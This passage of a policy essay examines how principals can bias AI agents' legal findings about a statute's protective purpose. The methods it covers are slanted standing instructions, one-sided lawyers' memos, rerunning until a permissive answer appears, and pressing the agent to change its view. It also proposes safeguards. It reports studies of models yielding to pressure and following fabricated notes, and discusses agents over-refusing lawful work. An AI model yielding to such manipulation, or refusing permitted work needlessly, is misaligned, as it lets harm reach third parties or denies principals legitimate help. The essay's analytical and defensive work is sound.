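A principal can influence many findings at once with an instruction that applies to every task, such as "describe a statute's purpose as specifically as its text allows". A more specific purpose usually covers fewer people and harms, so the instruction would free an agent with a protective-purpose filter from more laws. The instruction sounds like good legal practice and resembles Scalia and Garner's advice. It is also hard to object to because it names no statute or preferred outcome. A supervisor who reviewed a single task might not see it.

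The principal could also switch methods between tasks to get the more permissive reading each time. For example, it could tell the agent to be a purposivist about driving a van through the park before dawn and a textualist about flying a heavy drone there. Each instruction would be defensible by itself, and only someone who compared them would see the bias.

No experiment seems to have measured how much such instructions change findings about purpose. The closest evidence comes from constitutional law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) found that models' outputs were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt and to counterarguments. They conclude that using a model raises largely the same theoretical issues that human interpreters face, because people still choose how to frame the question.

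### An opinion from the principal's lawyers

A company may send its agent a memo in which its lawyers conclude that a statute doesn't protect anyone affected by the task. Hu and colleagues tested a much simpler version of this by adding one sentence to each case, reporting that a certain person thought the defendant had committed a crime other than the correct one. The table shows the models' accuracy. The last column gives a range because it combines the results for a lawyer and a judge.

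| Model | No opinion | A pupil's | A law student's | A lawyer's or judge's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 84.9% | 74.3% | 67.6% | 55.5–66.0% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 71.1% | 64.5% | 61.0–62.7% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 64.2% | 57.6% | 49.7–52.0% |
| Llama 3 (Chinese version) | 67.9% | 42.3% | 40.7% | 37.9–38.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 54.7% | 51.4% | 47.8–52.8% |

It is reasonable to give a judge's view some weight, but the sentence offered no reasons. A school pupil's opinion about criminal liability is worth almost nothing, yet it lowered Llama 3's score by more than 25 percentage points. A real memo would contain arguments and citations, which would give a careful agent something to check but could also make a wrong conclusion more convincing.

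The lawyers who write such a memo may sincerely believe it. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) reviews studies in which legal professionals saw the same facts differently depending on their role, and found evidence more credible when it favoured their side. An agent should therefore read the memo as an argument from an interested party, even if it has no reason to doubt the lawyers' honesty.

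### Asking again

If an agent's answers vary between runs, a principal can keep asking until it gets the one it wants. Waldon and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who put Judge Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. Of the answers, 68 were a plain yes, 18 were that the work could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and 14 were that it could be under certain conditions. At those rates, a principal who wanted a qualified answer would need about three tries on average to get one.

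If each independent run has a probability *p* of giving the answer the principal wants, the chance of getting that answer at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance per run, this is about 65% for ten runs and 90% for 22. An agent that reads a statute correctly nine times out of ten would therefore offer little protection against a principal who could rerun it freely.

Runs on the same statute are often correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one of them gives the wanted answer. Suppose the agent gives that answer in 10% of runs on average, but in 20% of runs on half of the statutes and never on the other half. Ten runs would then produce it at least once on 89% of the first half, or about 45% of all the statutes. If the agent always gives the wanted answer on one statute in ten and never on the others, the figure stays at 10% however many times the principal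 asks.

Repeated asking can happen without bad intent. Software often restarts failed tasks, and if it counts a refusal as a failure, it will keep presenting the same question until the agent agrees to act. The record of the successful run might not mention the earlier refusals.

A principal can also press the agent within one conversation, where the agent can see its earlier answer and defend it. Lee and Egbert told ChatGPT that its answer about the trampoline was wrong. It changed its answer and kept the new one when they asked the original question again. Stronger models seem to resist this better. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models and reasoning models kept their positions longer when users repeatedly disagreed. In debates, OpenAI's o3-mini kept its position for an average of 4.97 of five rounds.

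Molfetta and colleagues found the opposite pattern for documents, where larger models tended to be easier to mislead. A principal might therefore influence the finding more with an official-looking memo than by insisting, although the two studies used different models and kinds of question.

### Legitimate influence

An agent can't solve the problem by ignoring its principal, because the principal often knows things that matter. The livestock may really be healthy, and the company's lawyers may know of a decision that the agent's search missed. Good material also improved results in the same experiments that show the danger of bad material. Genuine documents raised the score of every model that Molfetta and colleagues tested on EU law, and adding the correct statute improved all five models that Hu and colleagues tested.

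An agent that never changed its mind would also make mistakes. It might keep applying a provision even after its principal pointed out that it had expired. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, discuss the same tension in judges, who must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the best advocate. To study it, they had models judge 15 cases that had divided appeal courts in the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, while other models of varying skill argued each side.

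Their judges heard both sides, which Suttle and Lillis note was traditionally thought to make a correct decision more likely. But an agent usually hears only its principal, so the openness to argument that helps a judge could make the agent drift towards whatever its principal prefers.

Human agents also face this pressure. Employees want to please their employers, and companies can look for a lawyer who will approve their plans, so being open to influence isn't by itself a fair objection to AI agents. But a company can easily make an AI agent forget yesterday's advice and consider the question afresh, which it can't do with a lawyer. Once it finds a wording that gets the answer it wants, it can use that wording on every copy of the agent. Waldon and colleagues add that judges have had decades to become wary of selective quotation from dictionaries, and may be slower to notice a slanted prompt.

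### Good faith and rationalisation

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast rationalisation with "a good faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law". This combines two requirements, and an agent can meet one without the other. The courier firm's agent could adopt Judge Githler's view that the key rule is mainly about theft. That interpretation is reasonable, since a judge has held it. But if the agent chose it because the firm wanted the keys left in the vans, it did not choose it in good faith, and checking the quality of its argument would not reveal this.

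A better test is whether the agent would have reached the same finding if its principal had wanted the opposite. Suppose a thief takes a rival firm's unlocked van and injures one of the courier firm's drivers, and the courier firm asks its agent whether the key rule protects the driver. If the agent now finds that the rule protects people in the street, on the same evidence and law, the courier firm's interest must have influenced at least one of the two findings.

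The agent's written reasons may not help much. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found that models' verdicts often depended only weakly on the legal authorities they were asked about. In one test, all five models were more likely to follow a fabricated note dictating the verdict than to change their verdict when the authority changed. So an agent may cite a committee report to support a finding it would have made without the report.

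O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent that relies on its own judgment about the law may reach radically unorthodox conclusions. A persistent principal could encourage such conclusions. If the agent instead predicts how a court would rule, the principal can try to influence the prediction. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the prediction must not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. These could change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. They compare the agent to federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule and clearly may not base the prediction on how easily a judge could be bribed. By the same reasoning, a principal's assurance that nobody will trace an injury to the unlocked van is irrelevant to whom the key rule protects.

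### When the principal can interpret the law

A company can only argue for its reading of a statute, but some government principals have authority to decide what the law means for their own staff. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. The president usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that would sometimes refuse to follow such an interpretation.

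Suppose a statute requires a federal agency to warn people downstream before it releases water from a dam. Government lawyers issue a binding opinion that Congress meant only to protect farmers' crops. After the harvest, an official orders an AI agent to release water without a warning while people are camping on the riverbank. If the agent must accept the opinion, the executive can free its agents from almost any statute by describing the purpose narrowly enough. If the agent may reject it, software can overrule officials legally authorised to interpret the statute.

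As a compromise, the agent could accept an official interpretation unless it contradicts the statute's text or a court's ruling. This would catch an opinion that no warning was required. It would be much less useful against a narrow account of the statute's purpose, because often neither the text nor a ruling settles whom a statute protects.

The usual checks on a principal are also weaker when the principal is a government. Lawfare's workshop proceedings list legal immunity, government payment of officials' damages and the prospect of pardons among the reasons lawsuits and prosecutions restrain governments less than they restrain private parties. Human officials may still refuse an unlawful order because they fear prison or disgrace, or because they have moral objections. An agent built only to carry out its principal's wishes would lack many of these reasons by default. Few workshop participants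 disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

Giving courts the final say would create a different risk. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if a single district judge could change how every law-following agent reads a statute, that judge's mistakes and personal legal philosophy would spread to all of them. As agents took on more important work, judges would also face more pressure from people who wanted to influence the agents.

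## Ways to make the finding more reliable

A principal can exploit any choice left to an agent, such as which method of interpretation to use or what to do when the evidence is balanced. Designers can make some of these choices in advance, give them to someone else, or remove the need to determine the statute's purpose. Nobody appears to have tested any of these designs on findings about whom a statute protects. The evidence comes from related tasks, and some designs are supported only by reasoning.

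### Prescribing a method

The most relevant experiment concerns the principles that AI companies write for their own models. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and phrased each as a command, for example that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models then read real ChatGPT conversations and judged, yes or no, whether ChatGPT's reply complied with a rule. The test set had 5,000 conversations, but to save computation the researchers used only 1,000 to compare all 56 rules.

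They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the models answers yes, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in over 85% of them.

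To see how the models read rules by default, the researchers also told them to read each rule narrowly, as a textualist might, or broadly, as a purposivist might. Where the two instructions produced opposite answers, the researchers checked which one matched the model's answer without instructions. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read a few rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. The type of rule may explain why models in the experiments by Nunes and colleagues instead gave a rule's words more weight than its purpose. A ban on dogs has a clear literal scope, whereas a command to support "life, liberty, and personal security" does not. A designer shouldn't assume that a model reads every law the same way.

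The narrow and broad readings were two of 12 strategies. The other ten came from the canons in Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law*, such as giving words their ordinary meaning. For the five rules that had divided the models most, He and colleagues ran all 5,000 conversations with no strategy and then with each of the 12. Disagreement was highest, or nearly highest, when the models had no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

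Part of this improvement may come from how the researchers chose the rules. They picked the ones that caused the most disagreement under the plain prompt, so almost any other prompt would probably have caused somewhat less. They also didn't test a prompt with an irrelevant instruction of similar length, which would have shown whether the legal content made the difference.

He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. One model judged conversations under each of the 12 strategies, and a smaller model revised the five rules on which those 12 readings differed most. In one version of the experiment, the smaller model proposed ten revisions at a time and the researchers kept whichever caused the least disagreement. In another, they trained it to reduce disagreement while changing as little of the text as possible. The best revisions nearly eliminated disagreement on the 5,000 test conversations:

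| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
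| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. A reply containing a cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so readers could disagree about whether it complied with the original rule. It obviously complies with the revised rule, which is easier to apply partly because it demands less.

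An agent's designer can reword the test that the agent applies to a statute, though not the statute itself. For example, "laws designed to protect people" could become "laws whose title, preamble or case law identifies a group that this breach might hurt". Any gain is uncertain, because the rules in the experiment were broad principles for chatbots and the models had no legislative record to weigh. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their revisions may not match what a rule's author intended. If five models all said that the District of Columbia's key ordinance existed only to prevent theft, the entropy of their answers would be zero, but they would all be wrong, because *Ross v. Hartman* had decided otherwise.

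### Predicting a court

An agent with a prescribed method still reaches its own conclusion about the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think it might be more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would probably decide. People widely accept that courts settle disputed questions of law, so this would tie the agent's decision to an existing human authority. Predicting the court's decision could also produce an answer where the legal materials alone don't settle the question.

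When a state's own decisions are inconclusive, a federal judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an "*Erie* guess", after a 1938 Supreme Court case. An agent could treat the key rule the same way. In the District of Columbia it would follow *Ross*, and in a state without a ruling it would look at how that state's courts had read similar safety rules. The agent's guess would have fewer safeguards, since a federal judge hears both sides before guessing and the losing party can appeal.

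The agent should also predict whether a court that had to decide the point would find that the rule protects the people at risk, rather than whether the victim would recover damages in a negligence case. Most courts that rejected claims over stolen cars relied on causation and never decided what the rule against leaving keys in a car was for. An agent that correctly predicted a win for the van's owner might therefore wrongly conclude that drivers could leave their keys behind.

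There are few express findings of that kind to learn from, and the opinions that contain them are imperfect data. Lawfare's workshop proceedings cite research showing that judges often deliberately leave out parts of the reasoning behind a decision. Prediction is even harder for questions that will never reach a court. Suppose a statute requires an agency to notify a committee of Congress before it acts, and nobody has the right to sue over a breach. The agent could imagine how a court would rule if it could hear the case, but it would then be attributing its own interpretation of the statute to a judge.

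Prediction also gives more influence to whichever judges the agents follow. To limit that influence, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases.

### Deciding in advance

A regulator or a group of lawyers could identify protective statutes beforehand and publish a list of them. Each entry would name the provision, the people it protects, the harm it is meant to prevent, the jurisdiction and the evidence for the finding. The agent would look up the answer, so the principal's wording of the question would not change it. Companies and injured people could also challenge an entry before an agent relied on it.

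Missing rules would be a serious problem for a list of every safety rule in a country, because many of them are town ordinances or agency regulations. Even specialists miss provisions in a narrow field, as government lawyers did when they surveyed unemployment insurance law, and covering every safety rule would be much harder.

If the agent follows only the laws on a list, it will ignore a new safety law until someone adds it. If the list instead contains the laws that the agent may ignore, a new law applies from the start. When someone forgets to list a law, the agent obeys it unnecessarily rather than causing an injury. A list of exemptions would also be shorter at first, because lawyers could begin with the rules that businesses find most burdensome. The risk is that those businesses would press hardest for exemptions.

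Either kind of list needs frequent updating, since an outdated entry could bind agents to a duty that the legislature has dropped, as Wyoming did with car keys. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes regularly updated legal databases that a system could query while it works, mainly to identify which jurisdiction's law applies. A database of protective statutes could work the same way. The agent should retrieve only the relevant entries, since Liao and colleagues found that models become more lenient about a rule when they see it among many others.

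Whoever controls the list can change the behaviour of every agent that uses it. An AI company might leave out laws that inconvenience its customers, and a government might exempt itself. *Legal Alignment* argues that outsiders should be able to see the legal choices built into AI systems, including which bodies of law they follow. Publishing the list would allow this, but people would still need a way to get a bad entry corrected.

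Even with a perfect list, the agent would still have to apply the statute's purpose to the facts. It might learn from the list that the rule about keys protects people in the street from stolen vehicles, but not whether thieves can get into the courier firm's yard.

### Defaulting under doubt

An agent that must act while still unsure what a statute is for can compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Let *p* be the probability that the statute protects someone the breach might hurt, *C* how bad it would be to wrongly refuse to break it, and *H* how bad it would be to wrongly break it.

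If the agent obeys the statute, it makes a mistake only when the statute is not protective, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it breaks the statute, its expected cost is *pH*. Obeying is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pH*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If wrongly violating a statute is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to violate it, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the agent should obey any statute that has more than a 10% chance of being protective. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

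Five of the ten jurisdictions with a known finding on the key rule's purpose treat it as a safety measure. As a rough estimate, that puts *p* at about 0.5 in a state with no ruling, well above the threshold of 0.1. The courier firm's agent should therefore tell drivers to take their keys. A wrong refusal would do little harm here because the agent can still do the job without the illegal shortcut, which saves each driver a few seconds per stop.

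A low threshold leads to many unnecessary refusals. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 statutes that each have a 15% chance of being protective. If it obeys them all, about 850 of its refusals are mistakes, for a total loss of 850*C*. If it breaks them all, about 150 of its violations are mistakes, for a total loss of 150 × 9*C*, or 1,350*C*. Obeying produces the smaller loss, but the principal may respond to hundreds of pointless refusals by switching to an agent that follows no law at all. The designer should include that risk in *C*.

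Strict obedience also has drawbacks for society. Lawfare's proceedings note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automatic compliance could apply rules more strictly than their makers ever expected. *Legal Alignment* gives the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should always refuse an act that may be illegal, partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve.

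The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. Because a slight rewording can reverse even a confident answer, the agent should not rely on the confidence it reports in a single run. It could ask itself 20 neutrally worded versions of the question and use the share of answers that find the statute protective. Three such answers would give an estimate of 0.15, high enough for the agent to obey. Asking repeatedly in the hope of a permissive answer would also work less well, because one such answer would count for only a twentieth of the total. This method would not correct an error that the model makes every time. To detect that kind of error, a tester could use decided cases to check whether, for example, about a tenth of the statutes the agent rates at 10% turn out to be protective.

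The designer should also set *C* and *H*, because a principal who could raise *C* by claiming that any delay would be ruinous could make the threshold as high as they liked. The estimate of *p* should not depend on who is asking. Lawfare's proceedings describe a hypothetical agent that learns a link between men and violent crime and then refuses men's requests that it would accept from women. Such refusals could violate anti-discrimination law.

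### Panels of models

A designer could put the same question to several models and take the majority answer. If five models were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time. If they all made the same errors, the majority would be right only 90% of the time. The real figure is probably between the two, because models learn from similar material. The five models that He and colleagues used included two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family, and all five tended towards broad readings.

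Majority voting also gives equal weight to the two kinds of mistake. A panel that followed the 0.1 threshold, using the share of votes as a rough estimate of *p*, would obey a statute if at least one of the five models found it protective. With independent 10% error rates, the panel would almost never ignore a protective statute, but it would unnecessarily obey 41% of the others. On vague rules it might refuse much more often, judging by how often at least one of He and colleagues' five models dissented.

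One model could also replace a panel of models by reading the statute under several interpretive strategies. In an exploratory test on a single model, He and colleagues found that three or four strategies produced most of the disagreement that all 12 did. The strategies that differed most often included narrow reading, broad reading, and a canon that treats a rule's omissions as deliberate. An agent could read the key rule under these three and obey it if it protects pedestrians under any of them. This would cost less than using five models, but every reading would share the one model's gaps in knowledge.

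If every model on a panel receives the same one-sided file from the principal, their agreement adds little to the finding's reliability, because none of them has seen the missing evidence. Some of the models should search for the law themselves, without seeing the principal's arguments.

### Asking a lawyer

The agent could also refer difficult questions to a human lawyer. Lawfare's proceedings accept that it should sometimes do so, but warn that consulting a lawyer about every legal question would make agents much less efficient and the proposal less attractive.

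The cost comparison shows when referral is worthwhile. Suppose a referral costs *R* and the lawyer always gives the right answer. Referral is then the cheapest option when *R* is less than both (1 − *p*)*C* and *pH*, or equivalently when

*R*/*H* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*C*.

If *H* is nine times *C*, and a referral is half as bad as a wrong refusal, the agent should ask when *p* is between about 0.06 and 0.5. Below that range it can ignore the statute, and above it the agent should obey the statute. With the same ratio of *H* to *C*, asking is never worthwhile if *R* is more than 0.9*C*.

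Many referrals to a lawyer will cost less than they first appear to, because an answer about a statute's purpose remains useful until the law changes. A courier firm with 200 vans needs only one opinion on the key rule to cover every stop. Referrals for unusual tasks save less, since each answer is used for only one decision. The agent should obey the statute while it waits for the lawyer's answer.

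Referring the question to a lawyer doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because lawyers also disagree, as the car-key decisions show. The principal should not be able to replace the reviewing lawyer for giving unwelcome advice. Since people tend to accept a model's polished answer, the agent should send the evidence and competing readings first and share its conclusion only after the lawyer has formed a view.

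### Recording the reasons

*Legal Alignment* suggests requiring AI systems to justify important decisions, as many public bodies must. In American administrative law, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends partly on the reasons the agency gave for it. A requirement like this lets people check decisions they could not supervise as they were being made.

One format for such reasons is an argument graph, which lists each argument separately and links it to the conclusion it supports. Researchers have built these graphs for trade secret law and for rules about who owns wild animals, according to Lawfare's proceedings. A graph for the key rule might link the New York committee's remark about joyriders to the finding that the rule protects people in the street, and the theft reading to the opposite finding. A reviewer could then see which step depended on a disputed claim and what would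 change if that claim were wrong.

The main objection is that a model's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. A log should therefore also contain things that a reviewer can verify without trusting the model's explanation:

- the documents it retrieved, with their dates
- who supplied each important fact
- the agent's standing instructions
- every earlier run on the same question, including refusals

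A reviewer could use this log to discover that the agent had refused nine times before agreeing, even if its final explanation was excellent.

Recorded findings could also work like precedents. Once a reviewer had approved a finding, later runs would have to follow it unless the law or the relevant facts had changed. This would give agents some of the stability that *Ross* gave judges in the District of Columbia. Later runs would also repeat any early mistake, so people affected by a finding would need a way to challenge it. Someone also has to read the logs, because unread logs don't help prevent harmful violations.

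### Dropping the purpose test

All these designs try to improve the agent's finding about what a statute protects. A designer could avoid the need for that finding by having the agent follow whole bodies of law, such as the criminal, constitutional and basic tort law that O'Keefe and colleagues would start with. Checking whether a provision creates a crime is usually much easier than determining whom it protects. A principal also could no longer exempt the agent from a criminal law by describing the law's purpose narrowly.

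The two approaches often lead to different results:

| Order to the agent | Purpose test with a 0.1 threshold | Named bodies of law |
|---|---|---|
| Tell drivers to leave their keys in the vans | Refuses where the rule's purpose is unsettled | Refuses if the named law includes traffic offences |
| Sail without pens after a vet certifies the animals | May sail, if it trusts the certificate | Refuses if sailing without them is a crime |
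| Search a home without the warrant that the constitution requires | May find no protected class or type of accident | Refuses |
| File a form in the wrong colour | Files it | Files it, unless that is an offence |

The named bodies of law handle the unlawful search better, and they don't depend on the vet's certificate. But someone has to decide where the "core" of criminal law ends. If it leaves out minor traffic offences, the agent might leave the keys in the vans, although basic tort law would still require it to consider whether that was careless. Including every offence would make the agent obey many trivial rules. Some important safety regulations carry no criminal penalty and would fall outside the named bodies.

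The agent would still have to interpret the law. It would need to know what counts as a "vehicle", for example. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that some laws depend on a mental state, such as intent or negligence, which is hard to attribute to an AI system. In tort law, the agent would even have to apply the protective-purpose test again to know whether breaking a statute is negligence in itself. A mistake on that test would have milder consequences, though. If the agent wrongly decided that the key rule did not protect pedestrians, it would still have to take reasonable care, and any criminal penalty would still count.

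A designer could combine the two approaches by using purpose only to add laws. The agent would follow every provision in the named bodies of law, whatever its purpose, and would also obey any other rule that probably protected someone at risk, such as a regulation requiring lift inspections. A principal who persuaded the agent to read a rule's purpose narrowly could then free it from the lift regulation, but not from criminal law. But the agent would also have to obey some criminal laws that no longer serve a purpose, such as an old ban on Sunday driving, until the legislature repealed them.
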